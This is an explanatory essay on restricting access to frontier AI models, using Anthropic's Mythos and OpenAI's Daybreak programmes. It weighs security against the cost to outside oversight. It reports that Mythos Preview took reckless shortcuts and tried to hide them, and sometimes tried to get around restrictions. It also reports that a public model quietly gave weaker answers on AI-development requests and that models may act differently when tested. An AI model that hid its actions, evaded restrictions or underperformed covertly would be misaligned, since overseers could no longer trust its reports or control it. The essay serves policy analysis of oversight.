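# Restricting who may talk to a frontier AI model: security measure or barrier to oversight

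## What it means to restrict who may talk to a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell most of them to anyone who opens an account, but they hold back a few. For those, the developer, sometimes together with a government, keeps an access list of the people and organisations allowed to use the model. Everyone else has to rely on what the developer publishes.

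Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a clear case. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in software, some of them in every major operating system, and the company had no plan to make it generally available. Roughly 50 organisations got access, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. On the same day the company published a report of more than 200 pages on the model's abilities and behaviour. In it, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on nearly every measure it has. (An aligned model acts in line with human intentions and values.)

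Someone who doubts a claim like that about a public model can open an account and test it. Only the approved organisations and some outside testers could do so with Mythos Preview, and a bank with a licence for security work is not an obvious choice to check a model for deception. Even the approved organisations could not test Anthropic's conclusion that human research, without much help from AI, had produced the model's jump in ability. The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved. Anthropic wrote that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Some external reviewers received more detail.

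Bucknall and Trager (2023) write in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* that restricting access to a model limits the spread of abilities that can be used for good or harm, but also makes outside research harder. They propose structured access, which lets people study a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the model itself.

### Four questions about access

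"Access" to a model covers four questions: whom the developer admits, how deeply they may examine the model, how long they have, and what they may say afterwards. A developer can be generous on one and strict on another, so "outsiders had access to the model" means little without answers to all four.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, observes that developers mostly decide who gets access to their models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By October the company had written rules for access. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an independent researcher can apply for the lowest of three tiers with a passport or other photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Only organisations can apply for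 the highest tier. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government and sets no target date for a decision.

Researchers describe depth of access with terms borrowed from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further. They add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. People who aren't approved to use a model lack even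 black-box access, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues is the minimum for an informative audit.

The time evaluators get with a model is easier to measure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades access by how deeply evaluators may look and how much the developer tells them about the model, and treats time separately. It found that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Besides causing delay, a longer evaluation gives the developer more time to change the model, so the evaluators may have tested a different version from the one released.

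Contracts and redaction limit what people may say afterwards. When Anthropic published its assessment of the risk that Mythos Preview might act against its developer's intentions, it removed text that could help misuse or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic let its technical staff read the full version, promised it to some external reviewers, and asked all reviewers to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. This provides some check on the cuts, though Anthropic chooses the reviewers.

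### Talking to a model and holding its weights

An interlocutor is any person or organisation that can send a model text and read its replies. Their messages go to computers that the developer controls or supervises, so the developer can record or filter the messages and close the account. By default, Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic with its Mythos models for safety monitoring, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These controls don't apply to anyone who holds a copy of the model's weights. They can run the model on their own machines, retrain it to bring out behaviour the developer suppressed, and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copy. Developers who publish their weights for download cannot effectively restrict who uses these open-weight models, so the dispute concerns models whose weights stay with the developer.

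An auditor can have deep access to a model without possessing its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model's internals through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Of the access types they compare, only unrestricted white-box access allows copying.

People can also receive a model's output without talking to it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic considers the risk greatest where users can prompt the model directly, and much lower where a product gives them only a finished result, such as a patch for a software flaw. Its rules therefore let approved security firms sell work done with the model, but not yet products in which the customer can prompt it.

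People who can only talk to a model can still get some of what its weights would give them. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher", so someone who patiently queries a model can copy some of its abilities without access to its weights. Grey-box access reveals more. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who see the model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design.

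### The circles of interlocutors

Developers usually open a model to one group after another, a practice called staged release when a review separates the stages. Mythos Preview went through most of the usual stages. A small testing team of development staff had sole access to the first usable version for 24 hours. Wider use inside Anthropic began on February 24, 2026. Before the announcement, Anthropic also gave the model to external evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test models), namely the research groups METR and Epoch AI, and government bodies. Some partner companies had the model for several weeks before April 7, which made them trusted testers (people or organisations that a developer picks to use a model before others may). Vetted customers came next. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries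 to the first 50.

The public got access last, and to a more restricted model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards (training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help). The less restricted Mythos 5 went to organisations already on the list. Axios noted that OpenAI was running a similar two-tier system.

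The current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the differences in their test scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards take effect. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the gap is under one percentage point, 74.6% against 75.3%. An outsider can therefore check a good deal about the model by using the public version. Only the people on the list can check what it does in cybersecurity and biology once the safeguards are relaxed.

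### Three harms

Restriction is meant to limit three harms, and it works differently on each.

A model may manipulate the people who talk to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without their full awareness. Restricting access reduces the number of people the model could manipulate, and Anthropic counts manipulation among the risks that the limited release of Mythos Preview significantly reduced. The restriction does not protect the staff and partners who still talk to the model all day.

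Restricting access can weaken protection against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, because the developer may rely on the access list instead of those safeguards. Anthropic had vetted its partners, so it monitored their use of Mythos Preview for misuse but did not block the exchanges that its filters flagged. This suits people doing legitimate security work, but a partner with bad intentions, or an intruder using a partner's account, would have faced weaker safeguards than a member of the public does today.

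Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of a model's weights, secrets or abilities from the developer's control. It includes theft of the weights and distillation against the developer's wishes. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. They think familiar precautions such as temporary accounts and audit trails can largely contain this danger. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, which Google sponsors, aims to produce guidance on such risks. A model could also exfiltrate its own weights. Anthropic's security specialists tried to get Mythos Preview to do this during the 24-hour test, and it refused.

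### The arithmetic of larger and smaller groups

Suppose that each of n people leaks or misuses access with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% with 50 people and over 99% with 5,000. A restricted programme can reach 5,000 people with 50 organisations of 100 users each, or 200 organisations of 25. The second combination is close to a real one. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, and the tier to which Anthropic is moving them allows up to 25 approved users per organisation. Vetting would have to cut p a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000, to bring the risk for 5,000 people back down to 5%.

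The formula applies to attempts as well as to people. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) summarises tests in which skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each had roughly a 7% chance of success, and an attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once 99.9% of the time.

The growth in numbers that makes a leak nearly certain also makes it nearly certain that someone will find a given fault. If each tester has a 20% chance of finding it, again an illustrative number, the chance that at least one does is 59% with four testers and 99% with twenty.

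However, the chance of finding a fault can rise faster than the chance of a leak. If each tester has a 0.1% chance of leaking, twenty testers bring a 2% chance of a leak. On these numbers, a developer could admit enough testers to find the fault long before a leak became likely. The comparison somewhat understates the risk from testers, since an evaluator using a version without safeguards can do more damage than an ordinary user. A 20% chance that each tester finds the fault is also a high estimate for rare faults. Anthropic recorded attempts by the model to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the replies it monitored inside the company. Even at 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt.

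Both calculations assume that users fail independently, which is wrong in both cases. Users in one organisation share its devices, passwords and security staff. If all 100 users of an organisation fail together or not at all, 5,000 users behave like 50, and the chance of at least one failure drops to 5%. But each failure then exposes 100 accounts, so the expected number of failed accounts is still five. Jailbreaks violate the assumption in a different way, because a user who finds one can share it, which sharply raises p for everyone who hears of it. The formula can still give the chance of a first failure, but it will badly understate how many follow.

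Testers share methods and blind spots. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with little time rely on existing tools, such as public benchmarks and shared prompt collections. If all twenty testers run the same benchmark in the same way, the chance of finding the fault stays near 20%.

The 24-hour test of Mythos Preview is an example of this. A team from three departments ran about a dozen kinds of check in parallel. If each check had had an independent 20% chance of catching a given fault, the team would have caught it 93% of the time. The team missed the most worrying behaviours, which included reckless shortcuts and some attempts to hide them. The reasons Anthropic gives applied to many of the checks at once, though a miss can also be bad luck. Its automated tests had trouble imitating very long working sessions, and the one-day limit drew attention to the most blatant failures.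 Anthropic also said that keeping the group small was in tension with trying the model in as many settings as its staff would later use. The behaviours were discovered only after the wider staff had started working with the model, under monitoring.

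## The case for restricting access as a security measure

A small group of testers will miss faults, but developers who restrict access argue that keeping the group small gives them time to correct a mistake before many people can exploit it. OpenAI made this argument in 2019 about GPT-2, a language model far weaker than any the leading companies sell today.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, it published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion, to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model on November 5.

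Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside research groups and watched for misuse. When it released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so OpenAI was gaining little by holding back the largest one. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own replica of the full model, ending OpenAI's head start after about six months.

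OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, which it announced in 2020. Instead, people joined a waitlist to use the model through an API, which let their software send requests to OpenAI's computers. OpenAI explained that it could adjust this kind of access if it learned of a harmful use, which it could not do with a published model. It dropped the waitlist in November 2021, crediting progress on safeguards. Google moved faster with its chatbot Bard, opening it to trusted testers on February 6, 2023, and to a public waitlist in the United States and Britain six weeks later. Google wanted the testers' feedback on the quality of Bard's answers as well as on safety, so an early-access list isn't always a security measure.

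Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, set out the theory behind these practices in *Structured access* (2022). He argues that a developer can find a middle ground between publishing a model and keeping it secret by offering "controlled, arm's length interactions" with it. People can then use the safe abilities while the developer withholds the dangerous ones. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. That is hard when the software runs on the user's own machine, so Shevlane favours cloud services. Bucknall and Trager later applied the same idea to outside research.

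### Why developers ask who the user is

Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in a web server may want to repair the server or break into it, and the request can read the same either way. When it does, a filter can't stop the attacker without also refusing the defender. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) concludes that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

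The strongest argument for restricting access is that it lets a developer give approved users more help than it gives everyone else. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer security requests and can help analyse compiled software without the source code. If OpenAI could not tell users apart, it would have to deny that help to defenders or offer it to everyone.

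On June 2, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards strong and precise enough to separate good uses from bad, and that to its knowledge no developer had them. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, though it had built the Fable models to block or limit performance in risky areas. Precision remains a problem. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

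OpenAI and Anthropic began with different ideas of who should decide who gets access. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could automate over time. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, whereas Anthropic started with about 50 organisations.

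### Getting onto a list, and losing a place on it

Project Glasswing had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it looked for those where a successful attack would do the most damage. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

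OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. Individuals apply online. They must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, and they have to protect the account with a physical security key before they can start the identity check. The key is a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it, so a stolen password alone won't open the account. For an organisation, an administrator submits the application. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and the defensive work it has in mind, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. What an applicant gets depends on the level:

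| Level | Who can apply | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on newer general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations, with a separate approval | Use of a newer model specialised for cybersecurity |

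Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Approval takes effect only after the organisation's owner switches the feature on for particular people or projects. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved network addresses.

Both companies use the same approach in biology. OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program through which researchers can apply to use the relevant abilities of Mythos 5.2.

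Developers also want to monitor the users they have approved. Partly for this purpose, Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempted misuse involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. Many businesses do not want an AI company to store their confidential work, so Anthropic's answer is to keep the records in cloud storage that the customer controls and run automated monitoring there.

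That system was not yet generally available in late November. Until it is, some Cyber Verification Program customers who already have "zero data retention", meaning the developer stores no prompts or replies, can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic is therefore letting some approved users of its strongest cybersecurity model work without the stored records it considers important for catching an intruder. OpenAI treats data retention separately from approval. Organisations that want to use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must first set up a separate form of safety processing.

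A developer can withdraw access much faster than it can grant it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. OpenAI can revoke an individual's approval if the person turns off the required account protection. Even if they turn it back on, they have to verify their identity again and reapply. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Sometimes a government makes the decision, as when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

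OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, withdrew Daybreak access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again. The company does not describe the fault, so outsiders can't tell whether it let unqualified people in. The episode still illustrates Shevlane's argument for keeping the model on the developer's computers, since OpenAI could take back access it had granted in error.

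### Fewer attackers, under their own names

The simplest reason to keep a list is that it leaves out most of the people who would misuse the model. The number of malicious users who get in is

applicants × share who are malicious × share of those whom vetting misses

If 1% of 10,000 applicants are malicious and vetting misses 5% of those, five malicious users get in. These numbers are illustrative, and the 1% is the hardest to estimate. A model that refuses less will attract people whom the public model has refused, so a much larger share of applicants than of ordinary customers may be malicious, and vetting has to remove more attackers than the permissive model attracts.

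Restricting access also works only if the people excluded have no equally good model to use. If they do, the restriction mostly inconveniences defenders.

Identity checks are meant to deter malicious users whom vetting misses. Someone who has shown a passport knows that the developer can name them to the police or their employer. This probably works well on a bank's security analyst, who has a career to lose, and less well on someone who works for a foreign intelligence service or has bought another person's documents. Tracing also works only if the named person is the one using the account. OpenAI's physical keys make it harder to take over an account remotely, though they don't help much if an intruder already controls the user's computer. Unauthorised users have reached a Mythos model despite Anthropic's access list.

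### Closer monitoring of fewer conversations

A developer with fewer users can examine each one's activity more closely. Suppose a public service handles 10 million conversations a day and its misuse filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Reviewers face 10,000 false alarms a day. If 5,000 approved users each have ten conversations a day, the same filter produces 50 false alarms, and a small team can read them all.

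But a shorter list of users doesn't by itself make misuse easy to spot. Approved security staff discuss malware and break-ins as part of their job, so the filter will flag a much larger share of their innocent conversations. If it wrongly flags 20% of 50,000 daily conversations, reviewers are back to 10,000 false alarms a day.

Misuse can be easier to spot when the developer knows what each user is supposed to be doing. An organisation that applied to test its own network has no obvious reason to look for a way into someone else's. A reviewer who knows the approved purpose can notice the mismatch, whereas a filter that processes one message at a time would treat the request as just another security question. OpenAI warns that it may limit the use of its more permissive models where it has little visibility, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform and it knows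 less about the user and the purpose. This approach therefore depends on the developer having both the records and an accurate description of each user's work. Customers who refuse to have their data stored leave the developer with fewer records, and broad approvals such as "security research" make the descriptions less precise.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic presents Glasswing as a "head start" for the defenders of critical software. That software already contains flaws, and a model that finds them helps whoever uses it first. For the head start to work, defenders must find a flaw, write a patch and get people to install it before attackers have a model that can find the same flaw.

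By June 2, less than two months after the announcement, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's smaller number is in one respect better evidence of improved security, because it includes only flaws Mozilla has fixed, while Anthropic's includes all those found. Anthropic itself describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. Until a flaw is fixed, users remain as exposed as before, and attackers would have reason to steal a list of unfixed flaws.

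Neither number measures how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. Some may have been too obscure for anyone to bother with. Later attacks would be better evidence if attackers with comparable models targeted the same flaws and succeeded mainly against organisations that had not installed the patches.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit depends on letting selected people talk to a permissive model. By mid-April, before customers had GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI credited Codex Security, a product that scans code and proposes fixes, with contributing to over 3,000 repairs of high or critical flaws. Defenders can apparently get a good deal of help from a tool that gives them findings or patches, though it doesn't replace a permissive model for work such as analysing malware.

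Restricting access also leaves out many defenders. Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. This matters less for shared software, because when maintainers repair a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits. But a hospital that runs a program written by its own staff gets no such benefit unless it has access itself, so giving large technology companies a head start may only make it wait longer.

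The argument applies less well to biology. A software company can distribute a patch in hours, while a new vaccine takes months at best to develop and manufacture, and then people have to be vaccinated. The case for restricting models like GPT-Rosalind therefore depends more on keeping dangerous help away from attackers than on preparing defenders first.

### Less output to copy

To distil a model, a competitor needs a large number of its answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. A distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards, so Anthropic treats distillation as a danger to the public as well as a commercial loss.

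An access list should make such campaigns harder. Passing thousands of identity checks is much more difficult than opening thousands of accounts with false details, and 25 approved users at a bank who suddenly ask millions of questions will attract attention. This assumes that approved users don't pass on the model's answers in bulk, which is one reason OpenAI bans resale and relaying requests for others.

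Developers can also limit distillation without access lists. Anthropic reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If the cut applies evenly, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many queries to collect the same amount as before. Anthropic does not credit access lists for the fall, and the new methods protect models that are open to the public.

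A list also protects less of the model than it seems to. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a distiller can copy most of its general abilities from the public version. The list protects the answers that Fable's safeguards block, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Those answers are the most dangerous, but a competitor who copies Fable's programming skill may recover some of the blocked abilities through further training.

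### Limits on the company's own staff

Restrictions on customers do little good if someone inside the company takes the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, catalogued 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its model. It advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and set up programmes against insider threats. As with customers, each person with access is someone a spy could bribe, threaten or deceive. But a company can follow this advice and still let its staff talk to the model through an internal interface that offers no way to copy the weights.

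The work of protecting the weights is unfinished. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It will use some of that time to protect the weights better. Constantin also reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is evidence of a serious effort, and also of how much needed repair at a company that has asked others to trust its security.

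On the same day, Amodei announced a different kind of internal limit. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The waiting period is a voluntary step toward such limits. Amodei calls it an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) and Constantin report that it may grow longer.

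Unlike the 24-hour test of Mythos Preview, which kept particular employees away from the model, the rule bars one use of it. During the 14 days, Anthropic could let many of its staff look for faults while keeping the model out of the work on its successor. The rule depends on two weeks being long enough for serious faults to appear. With Mythos Preview, they appeared once the wider staff had put the model to ordinary use, so Anthropic will probably catch more if it allows plenty of such use in that time.

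### A delay of months

One objection is that other developers soon publish models of similar ability that anyone can download, and no access list applies to those. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in cybersecurity, the field that matters most for Glasswing.

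Defenders of access lists mostly accept this, but argue that the lists buy time. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. That would give the first Glasswing partners a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months from the April announcement. If Epoch AI's gap held for Mythos Preview, the head start would be shorter, with an open-weight equivalent due in October or early November 2026.

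The lag could be longer for a restricted model than for a public one. Raschka measured the lag behind models that anyone can use, and a company that limits its strongest model to a list of approved users is further ahead than that measurement shows. Restriction may also slow competitors if it deprives them of answers to train on, though this effect is hard to separate from that of Anthropic's other defences against distillation.

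A few months can help an organisation a great deal if it uses them. Mozilla's 271 repairs will still protect people who have updated Firefox once attackers can download a comparable model. Organisations that had no access, or that still had many unpatched flaws when the time ran out, gained much less. The case for restriction is therefore strongest in the first months after a model appears, and a developer that restricts access for this reason has reason to admit more defenders as other models catch up. Anthropic has done some of this by expanding Glasswing and later letting security teams apply through its Cyber Verification Program.

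A developer that keeps releasing stronger models can justify a new access list for each one, so outsiders may always face some restriction. Each restriction may last only months, but by the time the public can fully examine a model, the developer may already be using a stronger one that is still restricted.

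## The case that restricted access blocks outside scrutiny

Advocates of broad access for independent researchers, meaning those whom the developer neither picks nor pays, object to outsiders always being a model behind. They argue that developers overlook faults in their own models because they have products to sell and because their staff test in similar ways, and that developers favour partners over critics when granting access. They add that people without access can't repeat the developer's tests, and that whoever has sole use of a powerful model gains an advantage that outsiders can't measure. They conclude that many more people should be able to test these models, under rules that the developers don't control.

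### Commercial pressure and shared habits

A developer that finds a serious fault just before a launch has to delay the product or announce bad news about it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that some researchers and staff feared their companies' executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Published test scores are firmer evidence of the effect of commercial pressure. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a public leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation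 and that differed substantially from the model it released. Outside tests often produce much lower scores than developers report.

Both episodes involved flattering claims about ability, not a missed danger. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release may even have a commercial incentive to exaggerate the danger. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that some people saw the Mythos release as a publicity stunt. Independent tests would help catch exaggerated claims about both ability and danger.

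Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a company's safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent its users around the world. They list many faults that outsiders found after release, including ways to get around safeguards by using less common languages.

Defenders of restriction reply that developers have good reason to look hard for faults, since a scandal drives away customers, and that they can examine a model more deeply than any outsider. Anthropic's own staff discovered the behaviours that its 24-hour test of Mythos Preview had missed. With more testers and more time, the company might have found them during the test without outside help. This reply is reasonable on shared habits, since a company can bring in a wider range of testers. It is less convincing on commercial pressure, which also affects what a company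 does after it finds a fault. A company will find it harder to play down a fault if an outsider is free to publish it.

### Partners and critics

Companies that run access programmes for researchers usually choose the researchers. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. The evidence is thin, since it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, a sample they admit is skewed. They also suggest that a backlog of applications may explain some of the silence. Better evidence is hard to get when developers don't publish whom they turn down. Even the names of those admitted can be secret. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* pointed out that there was no full public list of the organisations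 with access to Mythos Preview.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services from hackers. On April 21, 2026, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that CISA had no access to the model, though more than 40 companies and other organisations did. Security teams in essential industries often look to CISA to share information about threats and help them decide what to fix first. Some of the companies it advises could therefore study the new danger directly while the agency could not.

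It isn't clear that Anthropic was to blame for CISA's lack of access to the model. The company had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, and the National Security Agency was already using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA had lost more than a third of its staff. The White House's national cyber director was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traced CISA's sidelining to the president. Anthropic and CISA both declined to comment on the agency's lack of access.

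CISA got full access in June. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the White House had still not set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model. The case shows that an important public body can lack access for weeks without anyone having to explain why. It provides little evidence about favouritism, because CISA was never a critic of Anthropic.

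Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. This is a better example of restricted access blocking outside scrutiny than the earlier case, because the institute's job is to test models.

Supporters of restricted access can answer that Anthropic was choosing defenders rather than auditors, so it had no reason to include critics who had no software to repair. Keeping members' names secret may also protect them, since attackers who want the model would otherwise know whom to target. But a developer could keep the names secret and still publish its criteria, the number of applicants it rejects and a way to appeal. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for admitting vetted experts at different levels, but asks who sets the levels,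 by what published criteria, and what recourse rejected applicants have.

### Repeating a developer's tests

Researchers who doubt a surprising result normally repeat the experiment. Without access to Mythos Preview, they could only run similar tests on other models. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took publicly known software flaws linked to Mythos, told other models which file to search, and measured whether they found the flaws. Even with that help, every model missed the same four flaws, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a very high reasoning setting, found as many as two.

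Mythos Preview may be much better at this work, but Anthropic also describes a larger search, in which many copies of the model worked in parallel and went over the code repeatedly. According to the benchmark paper, the gap could come from the model, the prompts, the budget, the way Anthropic confirmed its results, or human choices that it hasn't disclosed. Someone with access could run Mythos Preview under the benchmark's conditions and learn how much the model contributed.

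A public version of the model solves only part of the problem. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, several independent organisations found that they couldn't fully evaluate it. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the model refused some test prompts, and Anthropic's system passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

Fable 5 also had a restriction that users couldn't see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weaker answers when it detected requests about advanced AI development, such as building systems to train large models. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers protested, and the day after the release the company apologised and said it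 would make the restriction visible. The small percentage is misleading because the affected requests came from a field whose members are especially likely to test AI models. A tester who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a hidden restriction weakened the answer.

Outsiders can check some claims about a model without using it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and any competent mathematician can check the proof. Likewise, a program's maintainers can confirm a flaw that Mythos found in it. Such checks work for claims that a model can do something, but no single output can establish that a model almost never deceives its users. Many of the most important safety claims are of this second kind.

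Broad access might not settle those claims either. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* summarises a May meeting of around 40 experts, who considered ordinary access through an API increasingly inadequate. Models may recognise a test and change their behaviour, so evaluators may need to see a model's raw reasoning and internal activity. The experts also warned that outside access can expose trade secrets and create openings for attackers. A developer would find it much harder to give thousands of strangers this deeper access than to let them send prompts.

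### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

Even when anyone can open an account, testing a model can break the company's rules. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited much of the work, such as jailbreaking, needed to find safety faults. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its model plagiarised other people's images. Researchers who need an account for other work may decide that a sensitive experiment isn't worth the risk of suspension.

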